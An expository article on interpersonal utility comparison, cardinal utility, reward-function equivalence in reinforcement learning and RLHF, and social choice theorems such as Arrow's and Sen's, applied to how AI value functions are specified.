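# Interpersonal comparison and cardinal utility in specifying AI value functions

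## Preferences, utility numbers and comparisons between people

Utility, in economics and decision theory, is a number that represents how a person ranks an outcome. It is cardinal when both the order of the numbers and the differences between them are meaningful. An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's utility level, or gain in utility, is greater than another's. Economists have disputed the validity of such comparisons since at least the 1930s, mostly with taxation in mind. The dispute now also matters for artificial intelligence, because an AI system that acts for several people needs a function that scores outcomes. When those people disagree about the outcomes, scoring them requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

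Suppose an AI system must schedule a weekly meeting for two colleagues, Ana and Ben, at 8 a.m., noon or 5 p.m. Ana prefers 8 to noon and noon to 5, and Ben's ranking is the reverse. These rankings give the system no basis for a choice. A vote between any two hours ties, because each hour has one supporter. The rankings do not even show that noon is a good compromise, because Ana's ranking would be the same whether noon suited her almost as well as 8 or almost as badly as 5.

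### Preference orders and ordinal utility

A preference order is a ranking of options, possibly with ties, that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the usual defence of transitivity, which is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. They would trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, leaving them with what they had at the start, minus the fee. Completeness is harder to defend. For example, a person with complete preferences must be able to judge whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty, or else be indifferent. Many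 philosophers think a rational person may neither prefer one outcome nor be indifferent.

A list of numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. These numbers, called ordinal utilities, record only the order of the person's preferences, so any strictly increasing transformation of them (doubling, cubing, adding a hundred) represents the same ranking.

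Sums of such numbers are therefore meaningless. If Ana assigns 3 to 8 a.m., 2 to noon and 1 to 5 p.m., and Ben assigns the reverse, every time totals 4. If both change their number for noon to 2.9, noon wins with 5.8, and if both change it to 1.1, noon comes last with 2.2, although neither person's ranking has changed. Averages also depend on which numbers are chosen, which matters for any decision under risk. In the encyclopedia's example, an even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and beats an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. But ordinal utility permits relabeling the 5 as 10, because 5 was already the highest number, and the second gamble then wins with an average of 5.

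### Cardinal utility from lotteries

To learn how far noon lies between Ana's best and worst hours, one needs richer questions. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed asking about lotteries. Set Ana's worst hour, 5 p.m., at 0 and her best, 8 a.m., at 1. Then offer her noon for certain against a lottery that gives 8 a.m. with probability p and 5 p.m. otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at 70%, then

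u(noon) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Had she been indifferent at 10%, noon would have scored 0.1, barely better for her than 5 p.m.

The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If they were 1 and 5 instead, noon would get 3.8, which is still seven-tenths of the way up. Changing the endpoints replaces u with au + b, where a is positive. This is called a positive affine transformation, and it changes the unit and zero point, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Utility is cardinal if these are the only changes that preserve its meaning.

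The procedure assumes that Ana values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the exact conditions for this. Her preferences among lotteries must be complete and transitive, as before. They must also be continuous, meaning that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Finally, they must satisfy independence, meaning that if she likes B at least as much as A, then replacing A with B in any lottery, with the probabilities unchanged, gives a lottery she likes at least as much. The theorem also treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall chances. Preferences meet all these conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the person ranks every lottery by its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. That function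 is unique up to a positive affine transformation, and economists call it von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

Both of the added conditions have critics. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people deny this when asked, but the encyclopedia points out that they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The French economist Maurice Allais raised a harder problem for independence in 1953. In a draw from a hundred tickets, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Yet many of them also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The second choice is the first with the $2,400 prize on 66 tickets removed from both options, so under independence the preference should not change. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility, and for people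 who choose this way the calibrated number may depend on which lotteries the questioner uses.

If Ana satisfies every condition, 0.7 describes her choices under risk. Whether it also measures how good noon is for her is disputed.

### Why one person's 0.7 is not another's

Suppose Ben answers the same kind of question about his own best and worst hours and also settles at 70%. Noon now scores 0.7 for both people. The table shows two sets of totals, one using these scores and one using Ben's scores multiplied by ten. Both versions of Ben's scores represent his preferences equally well.

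| Hour | Ana | Ben | Total | Ben, unit changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 5 p.m. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Noon wins the first time and 5 p.m. the second. If Ben's numbers are multiplied by a, 8 a.m. has the highest total when a is below 3/7, noon when a is between 3/7 and 7/3, and 5 p.m. when a is above 7/3. Asking Ana and Ben about more lotteries over meeting hours will not help determine a, since every answer they could give is compatible with every positive value of a.

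The gap is wider than this example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people could share one preference order over everything, lotteries included, even if one found some options wonderful and others a torment while the other found nothing very good or very bad. Running both scales from 0 to 1 is a neutral way to record each person's preferences. But treating Ana's 1 as equal to Ben's 1 is an interpersonal comparison, which needs a premise that their preferences over lotteries do not provide.

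### Levels and gains

Such comparisons come in two kinds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines both formally. A level comparison is a judgement that one person under option x is at least as well off as another under option y. A comparison of gains, which the encyclopedia calls a "unit comparison", gives the ratio of one person's gain or loss from one change to another person's gain or loss from a second. The person who is worst off can also be the one with the least at stake in a decision. For example, a colleague with a chronic illness may be worse off than everyone else in the office whatever the hour of a meeting, and also care least about the hour.

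Utility numbers can preserve comparisons of levels between people without preserving comparisons of gains, and vice versa. Suppose Ana and Ben are on a common scale. Moving the meeting from noon to 8 a.m. would take Ana from 6 to 8, and moving it from noon to 5 p.m. would take Ben from 1 to 4. Ben is worse off and would gain more, 3 against 2. Squaring all four numbers keeps Ben below Ana throughout but makes his gain 15 and hers 28. If only levels are comparable, the squared numbers are as good as the originals, so there is no fact about who gains more. Adding 10 to Ben's original numbers instead leaves the gains at 3 and 2 but puts him above Ana. If only gains are comparable, these numbers are as good as the originals, so there is no fact about who is worse off.

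Comparisons within one person's life are easier than comparisons between people. Ordinal utility allows comparisons of a single person's utility levels, and cardinal utility also allows comparisons of that person's gains. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, accepted only comparisons of a single person's levels as meaningful and rejected all comparisons between people. Different rules for combining utilities need different comparisons, so the choice of rule depends on which comparisons are available.

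### Robbins's objection

The best-known case against interpersonal comparison comes from Lionel Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Robbins accepted that a person values an extra pound less as their income rises. He rejected the step from this claim about one person to the claim that a pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one. A popular argument for redistribution relied on that step to conclude that transfers from rich to poor raise total utility, provided that production does not suffer.

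Robbins's reason was that no test could settle a claim about whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B does from £2,000, asking will not help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and introspection cannot reveal what another person feels. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Robbins wrote that one could call this hateful but could not show it to be false.

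Economists moved toward Robbins's position, but not immediately. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, documents strong resistance among economists who wrote on method between 1932 and 1939. Then Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, both former members of his circle in London, launched the New Welfare Economics, which tried to assess policies without comparing one person's utility with another's.

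*The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1989) starts from an inconsistency: economists accept progressive taxation and national insurance in practice but reject in theory the interpersonal comparisons that would justify them. The fact that governments make these comparisons does not answer Robbins, because he had already granted it. In his *Essay*, he concedes that people compare satisfactions every day, and that public finance assumes people in similar circumstances have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He denied only that this assumption rests on ascertainable fact.

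Robbins said so again in 1938, in a response to the economist Roy Harrod. In its opening, reprinted in Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he calls the practical implications of their differences "very slender". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes more of the response, in which he calls himself a provisional utilitarian, finds most political calculations that do not treat people as equal "morally revolting", and holds that the assumption of equal capacity has a justification that is "more ethical than scientific". Mises Wire belongs to an institute in the Austrian tradition of economics, which rejects interpersonal comparisons outright, so it had no motive to make Robbins sound more accommodating than he was.

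A better objection to Robbins is that the difficulty of comparing people's welfare depends on what welfare is. He had felt satisfaction in mind, and his argument is strongest there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice notes that comparisons are easier to justify if welfare consists in something more objective, such as the resources people have or what they are able to do and be. An observer can check these. But someone must still decide that they are the right things to measure, and that decision is much the same kind of value judgement Robbins described.

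### Value specifications and learned rewards

A value specification is the function, written by hand or learned, that scores the outcomes an AI system is to bring about. If the calendar system served Ana alone, her own utility function would be enough. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effects on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The paper concedes that a complete social ranking is unattainable in practice and that a partial one will have to suffice. An economist who shares Robbins's doubts can decline to judge cases where one person gains and another loses, but the calendar system has to book an hour. It could draw lots or let Ana and Ben take turns,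 but then whoever chose that procedure has decided how to resolve the conflict between their interests.

For many current AI systems, developers don't write down the value function but learn it from human choices, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs that a model has produced for the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores each output, so that its scores predict those picks, usually under the statistical assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. They train the original model to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, where λ sets the penalty's strength. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues,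 2024) points out that this method assumes that a reward or utility function models human preferences well and that optimising it will produce the desired behaviour. The paper adds that developers typically aggregate preferences across many individuals, which overlooks how far those individuals' values conflict.

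## When two value specifications say the same thing

Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten doesn't change his preferences, but it moves the meeting to 5 p.m. if a system adds his utilities to Ana's. Whether two sets of numbers are equivalent depends on how they are used, and the same is true of whole value specifications. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise for reward functions, the usual form of a value specification in reinforcement learning. Two reward functions are equivalent relative to an object computed from them, such as the best option or a ranking of all options, if that object is the same for both.

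The table lists the changes that preserve equivalence in five cases.

| What the system must do | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Rank sure outcomes | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Rank lotteries by expected score | au + b, with a positive |
| Rank language models by expected reward over many prompts | a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a positive and the same for every prompt |
| Rank ways of acting in a sequential task | Positive scaling, potential-based shaping (explained below) and some changes specific to the environment |
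| Train a language model under a KL penalty of fixed strength | r(x, y) + b(x) |

### Sure outcomes and lotteries

When every option leads to a known outcome, ordinal utility is enough, so any strictly increasing transformation preserves the ranking of options. Few real decisions are this certain; the calendar system, for example, does not know whether Ana's train will be late. Under uncertainty, a system usually ranks options by their expected score, and then only positive affine transformations are guaranteed to preserve the ranking, as Pitis notes in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023).

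Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities are on a common scale with a fixed zero, and (4, 4) is an outcome that gives each of them 4. One designer scores outcomes by multiplying the two utilities, a rule known as Nash welfare. Another adds their logarithms. The two functions rank all sure outcomes with positive utilities the same way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But they can rank gambles differently when each is used to maximize its expected score. An even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1) has an expected product of 41, compared with 16 for a sure (4, 4), so the first designer's function favors the gamble. The expected sum of logarithms is ln 9 for the gamble and ln 16 for the sure outcome, so the second designer's function favors the sure outcome.

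| Function | Sure (4, 4) | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 4 × 4 = 16 | ½ × 81 + ½ × 1 = 41 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2 ln 4 = 2.77 | ½ × 2 ln 9 + ½ × 0 = 2.20 |

The lottery beats the alternative under the product but loses to it under the sum of logarithms. It is worth as much as a sure (6.4, 6.4) under the first function and only a sure (3, 3) under the second. If the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Ana and Ben each value the lottery at 5. Both would therefore prefer it to a sure 4, but the sum of logarithms ranks it lower. Both would also prefer a sure 6 to the lottery, but the product ranks the lottery higher, at 41 to 36.

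The disagreement arises because the system averages scores. If it averaged each person's utility first, the lottery would count as (5, 5), and both functions would rank it above (4, 4), with scores of 25 to 16 and 3.22 to 2.77. The two functions would then be equivalent for lotteries as well. But reinforcement learning maximises an expected score, so it averages after the function has been applied to each outcome.

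### Many prompts

Developers of a language model have to choose among models that each answer some prompts better and others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe a model as a policy, which gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). They then consider one person, on their preferred reading the developer, who has preferences among whole models. If those preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, there is a reward function r such that the person ranks models by

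Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) r(x, y).

Their uniqueness theorem states that two reward functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences if and only if r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x) for some positive a. The offset b can differ from prompt to prompt, but the factor a must be the same for every prompt.

The offset b(x) doesn't change how models are ordered, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so b(x) adds the same amount to every model's total. Conversely, if two totals order all models alike, one is an increasing function of the other. Both totals are linear in the probabilities, so a half-and-half mixture of two models lies halfway between them on either total. An increasing function that preserves every such midpoint must be a straight line, with some slope a. Then r₁ − a·r₂ gives every model the same total, so on each prompt r₁ − a·r₂ must be the same for every response.

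Suppose one prompt asks for a drug dose and another for help with a letter. A correct dose scores 5 and a wrong one 0, while a polished letter scores 1 and a clumsy one 0. Model A gets the dose right but writes a clumsy letter, and scores 5 in total. Model B gets the dose wrong but writes a polished letter, and scores 1. Adding 100 to both letter scores makes the totals 105 and 101, so A still leads by 4. Multiplying the original letter scores by ten instead makes the totals 5 and 10, so B wins, even though the ranking of responses within each prompt is the same.

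The two prompts are like Ana and Ben. If the developer compares only responses to the same prompt, even with lotteries over them, each prompt has its own arbitrary unit. Whitfill and Slocum use the lack of a common unit to show that rankings of responses cannot always identify the best model. The units must also reflect how often each prompt comes up, since the formula has no separate weight for frequency.

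### Sequential tasks

In a sequential task, each action affects the situation for the next one. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

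Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping, but the added rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler example. Every step has a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever.

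Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which additions to the reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. They give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −4, so the round trip earns −2 in total, as it did before shaping.

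The same cancellation happens along every path. Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the potential of the starting state, and no action can change that. (Tasks that end need a further condition, normally a potential of zero in every final state.) The value of every policy from state s therefore falls by Φ(s), so optimal policies stay optimal and the gaps in value between policies don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change, apart from positive scaling, can make a worse policy rank best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

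Shaping is closely related to the positive affine transformations of utility theory. Skalse and colleagues show that such a transformation of the total reward along a path corresponds to scaling the reward function and shaping it with a potential that has the same value at every starting state. This kind of shaping changes the zero point when rewards arrive step by step.

A designer who does know the environment has more freedom. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions order all policies alike if and only if they differ by positive scaling, shaping and what they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's expected reward. A wider class of changes preserves only the optimal policies. For example, three policies might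 be worth 10, 9 and 0 under one function and 10, 0 and 9 under another. Both functions rank the first policy highest, but they order the other two differently.

Numerical closeness is a poor guide to how similar two reward functions are. Multiplying a reward function by a million does not change how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward function and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that remove differences due to shaping and redistribution, divide each function by its overall size, and then compare the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, it gives an upper bound on how much a designer can lose by optimising one function when the other is correct.

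### A KL penalty of fixed strength

So far, doubling a reward function has changed nothing. That stops being true under the KL penalty that developers use when training language models on human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the best policy under this penalty, where λ is its strength and π₀ the starting model:

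π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and λ is 1. The trained model then produces the better response 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards, which has the same effect as halving λ, raises this to 88%. Adding an offset b(x) still makes no difference, because it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor.

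Whether doubling the reward changes the resulting model depends on what the developer holds fixed. Whitfill and Slocum treat the penalty as a limit on how far the new model may move from the old one. If the developer fixes that limit, doubling the reward changes nothing, because the same model is still the best one allowed. If the developer instead fixes λ, the weight the penalty puts on distance, doubling the reward moves the new model further from the old one. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) relies on the related fact that knowing the reward up to scale determines the whole family of models that different penalty strengths would produce. The scale is still needed to determine which of them a particular λ will select.

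Sensitivity to scale extends beyond the KL penalty. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward function and ignores positive scaling, it must be the same for every reward function. This is because scaling any reward function down towards zero leaves the behaviour unchanged, so by continuity it equals the behaviour under zero reward. Pure maximisation avoids this result only because it is discontinuous. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change can switch the choice completely.

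### Inferring the function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. The classes of equivalent functions limit what it can learn, however much data it has. Many methods assume that the agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the actions' value. Skalse and Abate show that such an agent's policy determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. The policy also determines the scale, but only if the observer knows how sharply the agent's choices respond to value. An observer who is wrong about that sharpness will infer the wrong scale but still order policies correctly, and this is the only mistake about how the agent chooses that is guaranteed to preserve the order.

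*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimator can separate two rewards that produce the same behaviour, because the data have the same distribution under both. Researchers can pick one by convention, but that does not tell them which one the agent has. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) identifies a particularly simple candidate, the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes each action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit on what the data can reveal from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, where rewards for events that never happen are also undetermined.

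*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to learn a reward that approximately preserves how the players respond to one another, rather than the exact reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies several kinds of feedback, collected in one or more environments, and measures the remaining ambiguity by the volume of reward functions that still fit the feedback.

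### Does the designer have a choice to make?

One might argue that when two value specifications prescribe the same act in every case, a designer has no reason to prefer either. The premises are that such specifications are equivalent in conduct and that design concerns only conduct. If both are true, a designer has no reason to hesitate between, for example, a utilitarian sum and a priority-weighted sum that agree about every choice.

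The first premise is close to a definition, so the argument depends largely on whether two functions agree in every case. A designer who tests the product and the sum of logarithms only on sure outcomes will find no difference, but the two can rank lotteries differently, and the system will then face lotteries. A change in the environment can also reveal a difference that testing missed. Suppose that people accept half of the invitations a system sends, and that not sending one scores 0. One reward function gives 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. Another gives −99 for an acceptance and 100 for a refusal. Sending an invitation has an expected reward of 0.5 under both. If the acceptance rate rises to 60%, the expected reward is 0.6 under the first function and −19.4 under the second, so a system trained on the second should stop sending invitations.

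The 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues contains a general version of this example. Wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, we can choose any expected rewards for the actions and find a function that gives them those rewards in the new environment but was equivalent in the old one. Skalse and Abate show that this can happen however small the change is, and that changing the discount factor causes similar problems. These are worst-case results, and they rely on rewards that can depend on what an action leads to. Nobody would write −99 and 100 by hand, and a learning algorithm may happen to favour less extreme functions, but it has no basis in the data for doing so. The first premise still holds in all these cases, because the two functions agreed only about the situations that someone had considered and so were never fully equivalent.

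When training is imperfect, two reward functions that differ only by shaping can lead to very different learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using each cell's true optimal value as its potential. In principle, no state-based hint could be better. The agent kept an estimate of the future reward from each action. Learning converged quickly when all the estimates started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or at −1. Wiewiora had proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that shaping a reward has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to these initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko show that even adding a constant to the potential can affect learning.

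But the two functions still agree on how good each policy is compared with every other. They differ only as training tools, so the designer's choice between them is practical and doesn't involve values. Some other pairs are treated as equivalent but aren't fully so, because they can favor different policies. Functions that share only their optimal policies can disagree about all the policies that imperfect training might reach. Under a KL penalty of fixed strength, doubling a reward changes which model is best, even if training is perfect.

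Designers also revise and combine value functions. Doubling a reward makes no difference when a system only maximises its expected value, but if someone later adds a second reward, the first has twice the weight it would have had. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare the usual Bradley–Terry reward with the logarithm of the probability that people prefer a response to some reference response. For any single prompt and quality, both rewards rank responses the same way, but they can disagree when rewards for two qualities are added. If one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, their Bradley–Terry rewards, which are log odds, both sum to 4.39. If the developers instead sum the log probabilities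 and set λ to 1, training raises the odds of the first response against the second by a factor of about 1.8.

Wang and colleagues also show how a non-linear transformation of the reward can make a harmless offset matter. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the offset b(x), but the results of the transformation depend on it. Wang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the reference response's reward before applying the transformation.

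A designer who expects to combine a value function with others should count those combinations among the cases where two equivalent functions must agree. By that standard, the original functions were never fully equivalent, though one could reply that a revised function is a new specification and that the old ones did agree. If anything might be added later, shifting the zero point is almost the only harmless change.

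The last objection is that two functions can agree in every case, hold up equally well under training and revision, and still rest on different reasons. It is an objection to the second premise, not to the claim that the functions are equivalent. The logarithm of an agent's own choice probabilities is an extreme example. In a fixed environment, it accounts for the agent's behaviour as well as the true reward does, but it gives no reason for that behaviour. Skalse and Abate accept this kind of mismatch when the aim is to imitate someone, but not when the aim is to learn what they want.

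Reasons also matter to the people a system affects. If the calendar system keeps giving Ben the worst hour, he may accept that he had less at stake but reject the claim that Ana was worse off, even if both explanations lead to the same schedule. Reasons matter partly because they guide designers in new cases, and to that extent this repeats the objection about revision. But anyone who thinks designers owe Ben a justification as well as a schedule will reject the second premise, however closely the two functions agree.

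## Which comparisons each rule for combining utilities needs

Suppose the calendar system must choose between two schedules. Schedule X gives Ana a utility of 6 and Ben a utility of 2, written (6, 2), and schedule Y gives each of them 3. Adding the utilities ranks X higher, by 8 to 6. Maximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, ranks Y higher, by 3 to 2. Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, ranks X higher, by 12 to 9. The table shows how these results change when the numbers change.

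| Change | X | Y | Sum | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 2) | (3, 3) | X, 8 to 6 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 12 to 9 |
| Ben's numbers × 10 | (6, 20) | (3, 30) | Y, 33 to 26 | X, 6 to 3 | X, 120 to 90 |
| Ben's numbers + 5 | (6, 7) | (3, 8) | X, 13 to 11 | X, 6 to 3 | X, 42 to 24 |
| Ana's numbers + 5 | (11, 2) | (8, 3) | X, 13 to 11 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 24 to 22 |
| Every 6 becomes 3.5 | (3.5, 2) | (3, 3) | Y, 6 to 5.5 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 9 to 7 |

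Changing Ben's unit can reverse the ranking of options by sum, but moving either person's zero point cannot. The maximin ranking can reverse when Ben's numbers shift relative to Ana's, but it stays the same under any relabelling that is applied to both people and keeps all the numbers in order. The ranking by product depends on each person's zero point but not on their unit.

### Sen's method

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen turned this kind of test into a general method. His version of a social welfare function takes everyone's utility functions and returns a ranking of the options. The method first states which transformations of the individual utilities preserve all meaningful information, then requires the group's ranking to stay the same under those transformations. Economists call this requirement an invariance condition. If more transformations are allowed, the utilities carry less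 information and fewer rules satisfy the condition.

The next table lists the main cases, drawing on two surveys, *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) and *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d’Aspremont and Gevers, 2002). The multipliers a and aᵢ are positive, and a subscript i marks a number that can differ from person to person.

| What is meaningful | Changes that must not matter | Rules permitted |
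|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility, no comparison between people | A separate increasing transformation for each person | Dictatorship |
| Cardinal utility, no comparison between people | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Dictatorship |
| Comparable levels | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Maximin, leximin |
| Comparable gains | auᵢ + bᵢ | Sum |
| Full comparability (levels and gains) | auᵢ + b | Sum, maximin, leximin, rank-weighted sums |
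| Ratio scale: fixed zero, shared unit | auᵢ | All of those in the row above, sums of powers, product |
| Ratio scale: fixed zero, separate units | aᵢuᵢ | Product |

Under a dictatorship, one named person's preference always prevails. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the next-worst-off person, and so on upwards. A rank-weighted sum weights each person's utility according to their rank from worst off to best off. The product requires positive utilities. Dictatorship satisfies every invariance condition in the table, so the lower rows list only rules that also satisfy anonymity, meaning that swapping people's names does not change the result.

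The table assumes that the group's ranking depends only on the utilities. Blackorby and Bossert state the theorem behind this assumption. Suppose there are at least three options and the rule must work for every possible set of utility functions. Then a single ranking of utility lists, such as (6, 2) above (3, 3), determines every group ranking if and only if the rule satisfies Pareto indifference and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second condition means that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.

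To see why, suppose schedules X and Y have utilities (6, 2) and (3, 3) in one case, and schedules V and W have the same utilities in another. In a third case, let X and V both give (6, 2) and Y and W both give (3, 3). Pareto indifference makes X tie with V and Y tie with W, so the group must rank X against Y as it ranks V against W. Independence requires each pair to have the same ranking in its original case as in the third, so the rankings in the first two cases must also match.

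The economist Kevin Roberts argued in 1980 that a weaker Pareto condition and some continuity are enough for a slightly weaker result. Options can still be scored on utilities alone, and a higher score guarantees a higher rank, but options with equal scores need not tie. Hammond (2021) found a counterexample to this version and repaired the theorem with a different continuity condition in *Roberts’ weak welfarism theorem*.

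### Arrow's theorem

Arrow started from preference orders alone, the first row of the table. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) lists Arrow's four conditions. The rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking for every combination of individual preference orders. It must also satisfy independence, rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it (weak Pareto), and not make anyone a dictator. Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people.

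Majority voting fails the first condition. If one person ranks three options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x and a third ranks them z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Preference orders also leave out information that matters for fairness. In an example from d'Aspremont and Gevers's survey, three selfish people share a cake. In every possible division, the first gets less than a third and the other two split the rest equally. Majority voting ranks a division higher the less the first person gets, because the other two gain from each reduction.

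Given a single ranking of utility lists, Arrow's theorem has a short proof for two people. Suppose the group ranks (6, 2) above (3, 3), as Ana prefers. With ordinal utility and no comparisons, Ana's 6 and 3 can become any two numbers in the same order, and so can Ben's 2 and 3, without changing the group's ranking. Ana must therefore get her way whenever the two disagree. If the group ranks (3, 3) higher, Ben must get his way by the same reasoning. The two lists can't tie, because relabelling would make (7, 2.5) tie with (3, 3) as well, and so with (6, 2), although both people prefer (7, 2.5) to (6, 2). One of them must therefore be a dictator, and adding anonymity rules that out too.

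Sen showed that cardinal utility does not help without comparisons between people. The proof above used only two of Ana's numbers, and a change of unit and zero point can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For instance, multiplying 6 and 3 by 33 and subtracting 98 gives 100 and 1. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) states the general result that, under independence, a rule that is unaffected by separate changes to each person's unit and zero point must also be unaffected by separate increasing transformations of each person's utilities.

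Cardinal utility adds information only when there is a third option to compare against. Ana's answers about lotteries put her utility for noon seven-tenths of the way from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m., but Arrow's independence condition prevents the group from using 5 p.m. when it ranks noon against 8 a.m. Arrow's impossibility result therefore still applies to a designer who collects von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities from every user, unless the designer also compares utilities between users or uses a rule that violates independence. One such rule sets each user's best option at 1 and worst at 0, then sums the utilities for each option. Arrow objected that introducing an option everyone considers worst could then change which option comes first.

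### The sum

Ranking outcomes by the sum of utilities only requires comparing gains between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that the sum is the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and invariance to replacing each uᵢ with auᵢ + bᵢ. They adapted John Milnor's proof about decisions under uncertainty.

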